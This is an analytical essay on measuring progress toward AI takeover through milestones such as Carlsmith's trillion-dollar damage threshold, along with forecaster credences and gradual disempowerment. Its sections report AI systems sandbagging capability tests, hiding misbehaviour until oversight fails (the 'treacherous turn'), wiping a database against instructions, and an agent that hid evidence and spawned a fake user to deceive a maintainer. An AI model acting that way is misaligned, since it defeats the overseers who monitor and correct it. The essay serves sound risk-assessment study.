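# Choosing observable milestones for gradual and covert AI takeover

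## What does it mean to track an AI takeover by milestones?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain so much power that humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its future. There are no past takeovers to count, so researchers who want to estimate the risk look for milestones, which are observable events or levels that a model or forecast places between today and a takeover. For example, one of the six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) mentions more than a trillion dollars of damage from AI systems seeking power. A milestone like that suits a visible takeover, but it is less clear what to watch for if AI systems gain influence gradually, covertly, or with everyone's permission.

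### Takeover, disempowerment and power-seeking

Disempowerment is the loss of human influence over decisions that matter, whether or not any AI system intended it. It comes in degrees. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a milder version in which people stay rich, or even get richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks, and a harsher one in which they struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks wealthy on paper. A takeover is the permanent disempowerment of more or less everyone. It does not require a single AI ruler. Carlsmith compares it to the situation of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no one person or institution rules it.

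Misaligned power-seeking is a narrower idea, in which an AI system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith illustrates the boundary with an imaginary AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only A in certain storms. This could seriously harm people in B, but it is not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to get more processing capacity, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid. Incompetence does not count either. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price was still pursuing the goal its designers intended. Power gets special attention because money, computing capacity and influence help with almost any objective, so a capable system has some incentive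 to acquire them whatever the flaw in its objectives.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could also happen without misaligned power-seeking, if people and institutions kept replacing human work and judgement with cheaper AI.

Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", which covers a wide range of events. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, focus on severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and on "active" ones, where AI systems work against human oversight. They separately discuss "passive" loss of control, which comes from relying on AI too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both active and passive loss of control in one definition. Under a loose definition, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a chatbot that gets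 around a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event. The same work describes a scale from the safety organisation Apollo Research with three bands: deviation, bounded loss of control (severe damage that is hard but possible to contain) and strict loss of control (maximally severe and permanent). Only the last comes near a takeover, and a rising count of "loss-of-control incidents" could consist entirely of deviations.

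### Gradual or sudden, covert or open

How fast a takeover happens is separate from how visible it is, but writers often conflate the two. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, an abrupt large-scale event, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse. These differ mainly in speed, but her abstract also calls the decisive path "overt". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) combines speed and visibility by describing decisive loss of control as "an overt and quick takeover".

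They come apart easily. A gradual path is a takeover made of many small shifts of influence, none of them decisive alone. A covert path is one whose steps stay hidden, or look like ordinary activity, until they are hard to reverse. Each can occur without the other:

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Within a week, AI systems seize a country's weapons and communications networks in full view of the public. | Over twenty years, companies and parliaments hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each with a press release or a vote. |
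| **Covert** | Over a weekend, an AI system copies itself into the computers behind banks and power stations, and engineers find the copies only once they can no longer remove them. | An AI system that advises thousands of officials tilts its advice a little, year after year, towards giving AI systems more access. |

A takeover might well move between these categories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks, yet a single takeover could build up slowly and covertly and then end abruptly. In a hypothetical scenario from *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an AI system earns the trust of a company's executives by producing research breakthroughs, gathers resources and influence, and attempts a takeover only when it can confidently overpower humanity. Anyone watching only for the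 attempt would detect nothing during the long period when intervention was still feasible.

Some doubt that a slow, open takeover could succeed. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, and so depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. If he is right, strikes, bans and elections fought over AI would occur well before a takeover, and forecasters could use them as milestones too.

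### Three paths with little to see

Three ways of gaining power are especially hard to track with milestones. The first is manipulation. An AI system that briefs members of a parliament might select facts that steer them away from a law that would let regulators switch it off. The second is economic pressure. A bank might stop reviewing the loans its AI systems approve because competitors that stopped reviewing theirs now lend faster and more cheaply. The third is legitimate delegation. A government might pass an ordinary statute that lets an AI system allocate the health budget, and renew it every year because the results are good.

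None of these has to involve a break-in, a death or an insurance claim. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system's main route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling goods and services.

### Three jobs for a milestone

People use milestones for different purposes, and the purposes make different demands.

Carlsmith's premises are steps in a probability model. Each has a probability conditional on the ones before it, meaning the probability it would have if those earlier premises were true. Multiplying the steps gives the probability that all of them happen:

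P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that AI systems do a large amount of visible damage, and a 25% chance of a takeover in worlds where they do. The chance of both is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. The 25% has to describe the world after the damage, including whatever alarm and new laws the damage provoked, and people find that hard to imagine. Carlsmith warns that they may treat the steps as more independent than they are. The 10% also leaves out takeovers that happen without visible damage. If these happen in 5% of the worlds without such damage, they add 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%, and the total chance of a takeover is 13%. Carlsmith accepts that estimates based on his own premises are lower bounds, because catastrophes can happen without all the premises being true.

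A milestone can also serve as a question for forecasters. Such a question needs a date, precise wording and someone to settle the answer, none of which a step in a model requires. Carlsmith says his premises are not precise enough to "forecast" in the sense that matters to prediction markets. He would like others to make them more precise, but cautions that too much precision may exclude scenarios that ought to count.

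Finally, a milestone can be a trigger for action. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, proposes five severity levels for loss of control, so that policymakers know when to pause and intervene. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma explains that the jump from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether the situation can still be reversed. People can correct course at level 3, but by level 4 that ability may be breaking down and the AI system may be actively concealing what it does. IST's framework borrows the phrase "warning shot", which in AI safety usually means an early, contained case of misaligned behaviour that reveals a larger danger, such as a fairly weak AI system lying to its operators or breaking out of a test environment. A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for a response, and people have to agree on what they must do when it is reached.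 Thresholds are also hard to set because, according to Bengio and colleagues, it remains difficult to assess when AI models would be likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory safeguards.

A milestone that does one of these jobs well can do another badly. A trillion dollars of damage is a reasonable step in a model because it separates serious power-seeking from nuisance, but it would come very late as a trigger. An AI system copying itself to another server during a laboratory test is a good trigger for tighter security, and a forecaster could use a published test report to settle whether it had happened. But it is a weak step in a model, since it could lead to a takeover or to nothing at all. "AI systems have more influence over government policy than voters do" might be exactly the step a modeller needs, but no panel of judges could agree on the day it became true.

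### Sensitivity and false alarms

Whatever a milestone is used for, it can miss a real takeover or raise a false alarm. Its sensitivity is the probability that people observe it in time, given that a takeover is under way. If they observe it only when it is too late to respond, that counts as a miss. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that people observe it when no takeover is under way.

If fires break out on 10 of 1,000 evenings, a good alarm with a sensitivity of 90% rings in time for 9 of them. If it also rings on 5% of the 990 evenings without a fire, it gives about 50 false alarms, so even with a good alarm only about 15% of rings mean fire. Its silence is more informative, because the chance of a fire then drops from 1% to about 0.1%.

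If the alarm caught only 1 fire in 10, with the same false-alarm rate, the chance of a fire when it was silent would still be about 0.95%, so its silence would be almost no evidence of safety. A milestone with low sensitivity has the same defect. Years without a trillion dollars of damage are reassuring about takeovers that would cause such damage along the way, but they are very little evidence against other kinds of takeover.

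Lowering a milestone's threshold makes it more sensitive but also causes more false alarms. If every chatbot that slips past a guardrail counts, the milestone will hardly ever miss a takeover, but it will constantly be triggered when no takeover is happening.

### Why covert paths are the hard case

A milestone must be visible, but a covert path to takeover avoids detection. The smoke alarm comparison fails here because an AI system might respond to the presence of an alarm, while smoke does not. Carlsmith similarly contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to stay where it is.

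In a later essay, Carlsmith explains when it would be rational for an AI system to "go rogue", or seek power in unintended ways. The system compares its best rogue option with its best alternative, and the comparison depends on how likely success is, how much it values the power, how averse it is to the steps along the way, and how bad failure would be. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million but thinks there is an even chance that she will fail or get caught. Better detection makes the theft less attractive, but it may also lead her to wait for a safer opportunity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the AI version as a "treacherous turn". Revealing misaligned goals while humans can still modify a system or shut it down would be self-defeating, so the system has reason to behave well until they no longer can. Carlsmith thinks this good behavior could continue long after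 deployment.

Warning shots have the same problem. Carlsmith expects fewer of them as AI systems become more capable, whether or not the systems become safer, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts people will detect and correct. The period of open misbehaviour could be short or never occur. People would then see incidents decline and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that engineers had fixed the fault.

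There is some experimental evidence that AI models change their behavior in response to measurement. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. They also reproduce written reasoning from o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, that raises the possibility that its task is a test. These laboratory results are far from a concealed takeover, but they bear directly on milestones. A capability threshold that triggers restrictions is a milestone, and these models fell short of it when they knew its purpose.

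Carlsmith asks how well an AI system could hide, for how long and from whom, and points out that manufacturing and scientific research can require large, quite noticeable infrastructure. A covert path to takeover may therefore leave traces in electricity use, payments or construction even when the system's own conduct looks impeccable.

Other paths to takeover go unnoticed even though nobody hides anything. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who also co-wrote the IST framework, thinks the most dangerous scenario is one in which people lose control so gradually that they do not notice until it is too late. The bank that stopped reviewing its loans did so openly, and a regulator could publish the share of loans that no human checks. That share would rise during a gradual takeover through finance, but it would rise just as fast if the AI systems were simply good at lending and the bank could take the work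 back at any time.

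## Where do damage thresholds come from, and what do they measure?

A damage threshold is a milestone defined by an amount of money lost or a number of people harmed. It seems easier to agree on than the share of a bank's loans that no human checks, because governments and insurers already add up losses after hurricanes and cyberattacks. Carlsmith, eleven reviewers and a panel of forecasters all gave probabilities for his trillion-dollar threshold, so we can compare their estimates to see how much people agree about a step that seems observable.

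### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He considers whether six premises will all come true by 2070, and assigns each one a credence, or subjective probability, conditional on the premises before it.

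| Premise | Credence | Chance that every premise so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| **Possibility:** people can build such systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives:** people have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment difficulty:** systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
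| **Damage:** some systems in use seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| **Disempowerment:** this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe:** the disempowerment drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit every premise, since he regards the product as a lower bound. When he tried low and high credences for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moves between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

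The 65% for the damage premise is conditional. On the same numbers, the unconditional probability that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 is about 14%.

### Why a trillion?

Carlsmith offers the trillion-dollar figure to illustrate what he means by "high-impact", and introduces it with the word "say". For scale, he notes that Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion and the Chernobyl nuclear accident about $770 billion, both in 2021 dollars, and that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 in the United States at about $16 trillion. The threshold is therefore about six times the cost of Katrina. The pandemic cost sixteen times the threshold in the United States alone, and humanity came out of it still able to decide its own future. A trillion dollars of damage is far short of disempowerment, as Carlsmith acknowledges when he explains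 why he gives the disempowerment premise only 40%. He adds that a world which has let AI systems do that much harm is in a dire position, and may or may not recover.

His reasons for the 65% are mostly about how people will behave. If misaligned systems are tempting to use, he expects the less careful developers to use them and their competitors to follow to avoid falling behind. He is pessimistic about international coordination, comparing the problem to climate change, and he doubts that companies will take full account of harms that fall mainly on the long-term future. The remaining 35% comes largely from the chance that people step in earlier. He expects a good number of warning shots before any failure on this scale, so the damage premise can come true only if people respond to them badly. The systems might also be too limited, or too focused on the short term, to do so much harm. And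 developers, markets and regulators have strong reasons to prevent failures that cost trillions.

A damage total therefore depends on both how hard AI systems try to gain power and how well people contain them. A low total could mean that the systems are well behaved, that they behave badly but people keep catching them, or that they are waiting for a better time to seek power.

Carlsmith's trillion-dollar damage threshold belongs to one way of dividing the path to a takeover into steps, and his estimate does not depend on it. In an appendix, he restates the argument with three premises instead of six, partly to check whether the number of premises was distorting his answer. The shorter version goes straight from the difficulty of alignment to a catastrophic loss of human power. His credences in the three premises are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He adjusted his numbers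 to be consistent across versions, so the match does not independently confirm the estimate.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new credences for the separate premises, so the revision doesn't show whether he now thinks the damage more likely. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023) repeats the figure of more than 10%, this time for the chance that he lives to see the disempowerment happen. Oxford University Press published it in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

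It is unclear whether the published 2025 chapter kept the trillion-dollar figure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes his statement of the argument directly from that chapter, and the premise in his statement is only that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans "in high-impact ways". This is only weak evidence that the figure was dropped, because the abstract of the 2021 report uses the same wording and the figure appears a few pages later. Without a figure, each reader has to decide what counts as high-impact, so the premise no longer sets a damage threshold.

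### Ratings from 10% to 95%

Eleven of the 2021 report's twelve reviewers gave their own probability for the damage premise, ranging from 10% to 95%. For the disempowerment premise, the range was less than 1% to 95%. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In May 2023, their combined figures were 25% for damage and 5% for disempowerment.

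A spread from 10% to 95% suggests wild disagreement over whether AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage. But these are again conditional credences. Multiplying each person's first four credences gives the chance they implicitly assign to the damage itself, and the order changes:

| | Damage, if the earlier premises are true | Disempowerment, if the damage happens | Implied chance of the damage by 2070 |
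|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 47% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| An anonymous reviewer | 10% | 90% | 4% |
| David Wallace | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| David Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.005% |

Wallace gave the damage premise the highest rating of anyone, and the anonymous reviewer gave it the lowest. Yet the anonymous reviewer thinks the damage is slightly more likely to happen than Wallace does, because Wallace gives only a 10% chance that people will be able to build such systems by 2070. If 2070 arrived without a trillion dollars of damage, neither would be surprised, and their disagreement about what misaligned systems would do would remain unresolved.

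The superforecasters and Carlsmith give similar probabilities for the damage, at 10% and 14%. The superforecasters are more confident than he is that people will build powerful systems and find them hard to align, which makes up for most of their doubt about the damage premise. But he thinks a world with that much damage has a 40% chance of ending in disempowerment, while they think it has a 5% chance, so seeing the damage happen would not settle their disagreement.

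The superforecasters' separate numbers deserve limited weight. Their six medians multiply to a 0.2% chance of an existential catastrophe, but they said 1% when asked for the overall probability. Carlsmith moved his own estimate only somewhat towards theirs, because their written arguments did not persuade him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people would notice misaligned power-seeking and stop it. The anonymous reviewer is optimistic that warning shots and the reactions to them will prevent high-impact failures. That explains the 10%, and it may also explain the 90% that follows, since a trillion dollars of damage would mean that the defences this reviewer trusts had already failed. The superforecasters seem to expect that the world could suffer very expensive damage and recover. Nate Soares,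 the twelfth reviewer, did not rate damage separately. He gave a single probability of 95% to everything from the use of misaligned systems to catastrophe, assuming that people can build such systems and that alignment is hard. He thinks AI systems can do high-impact harm that people can still correct only within a narrow range of capability. If so, the world might pass through the trillion-dollar stage too quickly for anyone to make use of it.

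Thorstad gives a reason to rate damage and disempowerment very differently. Money helps with most people's goals, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Evidence that AI systems seek some power is therefore poor evidence that they would seek all of it. This is a good objection to treating a trillion dollars of damage as the first step in a takeover by one ambitious system. It has less force against Carlsmith's wording, in which the power-seeking disempowers humanity "in aggregate", because many systems could each take a limited amount of power and together leave people with very little.

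Individual ratings are unstable too. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that his credences first gave a 3% chance of catastrophe, but that he later thought he had set the damage premise too low and would say something more like 4%. If his other credences stayed the same, his credence in the damage premise would have to rise by a third, for example from 45% to 60%.

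Some of the spread may come from different readings of the premise rather than different expectations. Carlsmith concedes that people who disagree about a premise may not have the same thing in mind. This premise covers both a trillion-dollar disaster in a single month and fifty years of thefts and frauds that add up to a trillion dollars. A reviewer who imagines the single disaster has a much rarer event in mind than one who imagines the thefts and frauds.

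### Smaller sums for earlier decisions

Other authors use much lower figures because they want people to act long before a takeover is close. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "tripwires", abilities that should trigger strong safeguards as soon as an AI model has them. One example is the ability to guide an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. To qualify, an ability must create either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe that costs society more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one that costs more than $10 billion. If, for illustration, "nontrivial" meant 1% and "substantial" meant 10%, the expected loss would be $1 billion at either limit.

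People use the dollar figure only to choose which abilities to test for, and they can observe those abilities in a test before any loss occurs. Karnofsky also excludes harm that society could quickly learn to prevent. For example, an AI model that is good at fraud might cause some early losses, but the total might never get very large if banks improved their fraud detection. His figure is therefore a forecast of damage after people have adapted, and it can be too high or too low.

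Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, needed a figure for a different purpose. Their Loss of Control Playbook sets out the scale that runs from easily contained deviations through bounded to strict, or permanent, loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 of these were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They then used the cost to represent both severity (how many people a scenario harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Each scenario's position on a scale from 0 to 100 is

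100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that a loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. On this scale Carlsmith's trillion dollars would score about 81.

Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. They adapted this figure from the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. That was the highest limit available. The same assessment set a limit of only $100 million in direct losses for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that caused $500 million in losses would therefore be a deviation on their scale, but it would be well over the line if they had used the limit for floods.

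| Source | Sum | What has to reach it | Causes that count | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Over $1 trillion, in 2021 dollars | All incidents up to 2070 together | Power-seeking that results from flawed objectives | Step in a probability model |
| Karnofsky | Over $100 billion (nontrivial likelihood) or $10 billion (substantial likelihood) | One possible catastrophe | Wide use of a model with a dangerous ability and no strong safeguards | Choice of abilities that trigger safeguards |
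| Stix and colleagues | About $1.4 billion | One event | Misalignment or other malfunction | Line between deviation and bounded loss of control |
| US risk assessment, physical events | Over $100 million in direct losses, in 2011 | One event | Natural disaster, or cyberattack on physical infrastructure | Choice of national-level events |

The largest figure is 10,000 times the smallest, though their authors are not disagreeing about anything, since the figures do different jobs.

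Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact and that cost may be an imperfect measure, and they suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives. They use one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so every scenario gets the same score on both. This is a problem for gradual takeovers, because the chart can't show a change that costs almost nothing but is impossible to reverse. They consider the two scores roughly equivalent for the 12 scenarios they plotted, which include pandemics, wars and extinction, but the scores should differ for a parliament that hands its budget to an AI system and can never take it back. Stix and colleagues also reasonably leave out human disempowerment, the outcome that defines a takeover, because it is too uncertain for a method that needs prices.

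Some definitions of loss of control don't specify a sum of money. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists behaviours, such as subverting oversight or operating beyond the scope that people intended. With these definitions, nobody has to calculate losses, but very small events can qualify. Stix and colleagues point out that an AI system that cheats to get a high test score arguably meets the European definition already. So does a coding system that wiped a production database after its users had explicitly told it not to change anything. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify, respond to and report. Officials who receive these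 reports will still want a way to tell an incident like the wiped database from the beginning of a catastrophe.

### What goes into the total

What a damage threshold measures depends heavily on the period it covers. A trillion dollars spread from 2021 to 2070 is about $20 billion a year, or an eighth of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. AI systems could do that much damage without a single memorable disaster, and nobody would notice when the total passed a trillion. The same sum lost in one summer would be evidence of something quite different. Inflation also matters over long periods. At 2% a year, a trillion 2021 dollars would be equivalent to about $2.6 trillion in 2070, so a forecaster who forgot to adjust would declare the threshold crossed much too early.

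Someone also has to decide which losses count, based on their cause. Suppose an AI system empties a pension fund. The loss counts towards Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold if the system was seeking power, but the same loss doesn't count if the system made a bad investment or obeyed a criminal. Stix and colleagues draw the boundary elsewhere, accepting ordinary malfunctions as well as misalignment as causes of loss of control. Applying a damage threshold specific to misaligned power-seeking therefore still requires answering difficult questions about what an AI system was trying to do, which measuring damage might seem to avoid.

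A damage threshold in dollars must either put a monetary value on deaths or count them separately. At $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths add $1 trillion to the total, on top of any property damage. If only property and lost income count, the same deaths might add very little. The Strategic National Risk Assessment's threshold for physical events covers "direct economic losses", while Karnofsky means total damage to society, which is much broader. People also disagree about whether to include money spent on defence.

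Finally, a damage total can be gross or net of benefits. The damage premise is most naturally about gross damage. Karnofsky argues that, in principle, the expected damage that safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including any delay to useful applications. That comparison is sensible for deciding whether a safeguard is worthwhile, but tracking a takeover by net damage could be badly misleading, because people will trust an AI system with more power if they find it extremely useful.

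An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. Between 2031 and 2040, AI systems that manage purchasing for large companies secretly divert money to rent computing power for themselves. Auditors find 200 incidents, spread evenly over the ten years. The average loss is $6 billion and the largest is $90 billion. For $400 billion of the losses, investigators cannot rule out that human fraudsters gave the instructions. Over the same decade, the systems save their users $500 billion.

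| Rule for counting | Total | Over $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, whole decade | $1.2 trillion | Yes |
| All cases, one year at a time | $120 billion | No |
| Largest single case | $90 billion | No |
| Only cases with a proven flaw in the AI system's objectives | $800 billion | No |
| All cases, minus the savings | $700 billion | No |
| All cases, without money that only changed hands | Possibly close to zero | No |

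The AI systems behave identically in every row. Carlsmith's word "collectively" favours adding up the damage over the whole decade, but his premise also requires that the damage result from flawed objectives, and whether that condition is met depends on how investigators treat the doubtful $400 billion. The damage in the largest case is just below Karnofsky's higher threshold and more than sixty times Stix and colleagues' threshold.

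The last row follows from an ordinary way of measuring harm to society as a whole. The $1.2 trillion the companies lost went to the owners of the data centres, so an economist might count only the disruption and the wasted effort as harm. The AI systems would have the same extra computing power however the harm was measured.

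## Can a takeover happen without large visible damage?

In the purchasing example, auditors could at least trace the missing money. Damage thresholds would be much less useful if nobody lost money during a takeover, or if the losses came only after people could no longer do anything about them. Some researchers think this could happen, because capable AI systems would have good reason to avoid open conflict, because they could also gain power by doing useful work, or because institutions could stop serving people without any AI system planning it. Sceptics reply that so much power could hardly change hands without somebody getting hurt and complaining.

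### Why a capable system might avoid open conflict

Carlsmith expects fewer warning shots from more capable systems because they can better foresee getting caught. He adds that training could correct a system's visible behaviour without changing its objectives. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect.

Hiding does not require foresight. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's reproduction rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing whenever they were in the test environment. Ofria then randomised the test inputs to make them harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to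 perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some of them passed the test and the population's reproduction rate kept rising.

If Soares is right that only a narrow range of capability produces failures that are both serious and correctable, it matters how long AI development stays in that range. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a scenario from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. AI goes from having fairly moderate effects to being superhuman in a few months, which is less time than insurers can take to settle the claims from one hurricane.

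This argument applies only to systems with goals long-term enough that waiting helps achieve them. It also better explains why damage might be delayed than why it would never happen, since a system that waits until it cannot lose could still be extremely destructive when it acts.

### Power through useful work

A misaligned system might not need to attack anyone if people keep giving it power in return for its work. Carlsmith imagines scientists who engineer chimpanzees more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory. In return for food and entertainment, the chimpanzees design vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies. They don't care about being helpful, and would take power if that got them more food. Even so, people would find it very hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic. Some politicians would use them to win elections, and politicians who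 refused their help would lose.

Each of these decisions benefits the person who makes it, so the accounts would show a series of gains. An AI system could acquire money, access and allies in the same way, and none of this would count toward a damage threshold.

An AI supplier with a huge income does not yet control its customers, because they can cancel. Peaceful trade leads to a takeover only if cancelling becomes far too expensive or the AI uses its earnings to prevent it. People may well get hurt at that stage.

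### How institutions could drift without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar end point without assuming that any AI system wants power. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and argue that nothing guarantees this will continue.

People keep these institutions serving their interests partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because the institutions need them. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies have to hire people and sell to them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies are limited, because one that ruins the community that believes in it tends to disappear with that community.

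AI could remove this need for people. If AI systems do most of the work, strikes lose their effect and governments can fund themselves by taxing AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a rentier state, whose government relies on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Dictators currently need human guards, who might disobey or stage a coup, but automated security forces could replace them. AI systems would also act more effectively on existing bad incentives. For example, if addictive entertainment is profitable, they could make it more addictive than people have.

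Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can make each other worse as well as correct each other. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Some corrections only move the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If enough institutions drift in this way, people lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

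GDP would grow quickly during much of a gradual takeover, and many other familiar statistics could look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, in which elections continue but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones. In their simplified model of automation, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task, so a forecaster who watched wages would be most reassured shortly before the collapse. The worst harm comes late, when AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, or when markets stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. Kulveit and colleagues also propose direct measures of human influence, which might show the loss of that influence sooner.

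Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest in the step from institutions needing people less to a permanent loss of control. They describe a plausible mechanism, but there is no historical case to test it on, because no country has ever been able to do without people. Norway has earned large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, but it still needs Norwegian workers and taxpayers, so it does not show how a state would behave if it needed nobody.

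### From a slow failure to a three-year warning

This worry is older than today's AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues recount that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included the possibility that evolutionary development would slowly erode humanity's potential or core values.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, Christiano argued in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that sudden disempowerment was unlikely. Instead, machine learning would make people better at getting whatever they can measure, which could lead to "a slow-rolling catastrophe". A school that measures exam results, for example, might get excellent results without educating its pupils well. Training could also produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. The problem of pursuing what can be measured also applies to damage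 thresholds, because a damage total is itself a measurement. If managers reward AI systems for low reported losses, the systems may reduce reporting without preventing the losses.

Kasirzadeh's (2024) accumulative path involves much more harm along the way. In Jedlička's summary, it combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together these harms could easily cost a trillion dollars, even if no single one did. Her scenario is a good reason to distrust a threshold for single events, but it might well cross a cumulative threshold like Carlsmith's.

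By 2026 Christiano expected events to move much faster. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots", and that even a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thought the odds were roughly even if development continued as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. Like Carlsmith's credences, these are personal judgements.

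The mechanism he describes begins with training. In Toronto, he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that training rewards AI systems for high scores, not for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano had gone further in a statement that September (reported in Chinese by 凤凰网, *OpenAI新董事严厉警告*, 2026). He wrote that researchers had long seen a theoretical possibility that such training would lead AI agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents suggested the possibility was more than theoretical. He expects the process to be fast because AI systems are getting better at AI research, so each generation could help build the next.

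Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards. But this mechanism doesn't require large losses beforehand, and he told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. He also argued that humans could have very little chance of controlling a system even if it was trained entirely inside a data centre. If so, the most important changes might happen where no outsider could observe them.

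### Why there might be something to see

The most direct reply is that weak, clumsy systems come before strong ones. Field describes a case that Christiano used in his lectures. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the request. The deception was fairly sophisticated, but people still discovered it. Cases like this are a good reason to expect incidents before a takeover, but a much weaker reason to expect a trillion dollars of damage, because failures do little harm if people catch them early.

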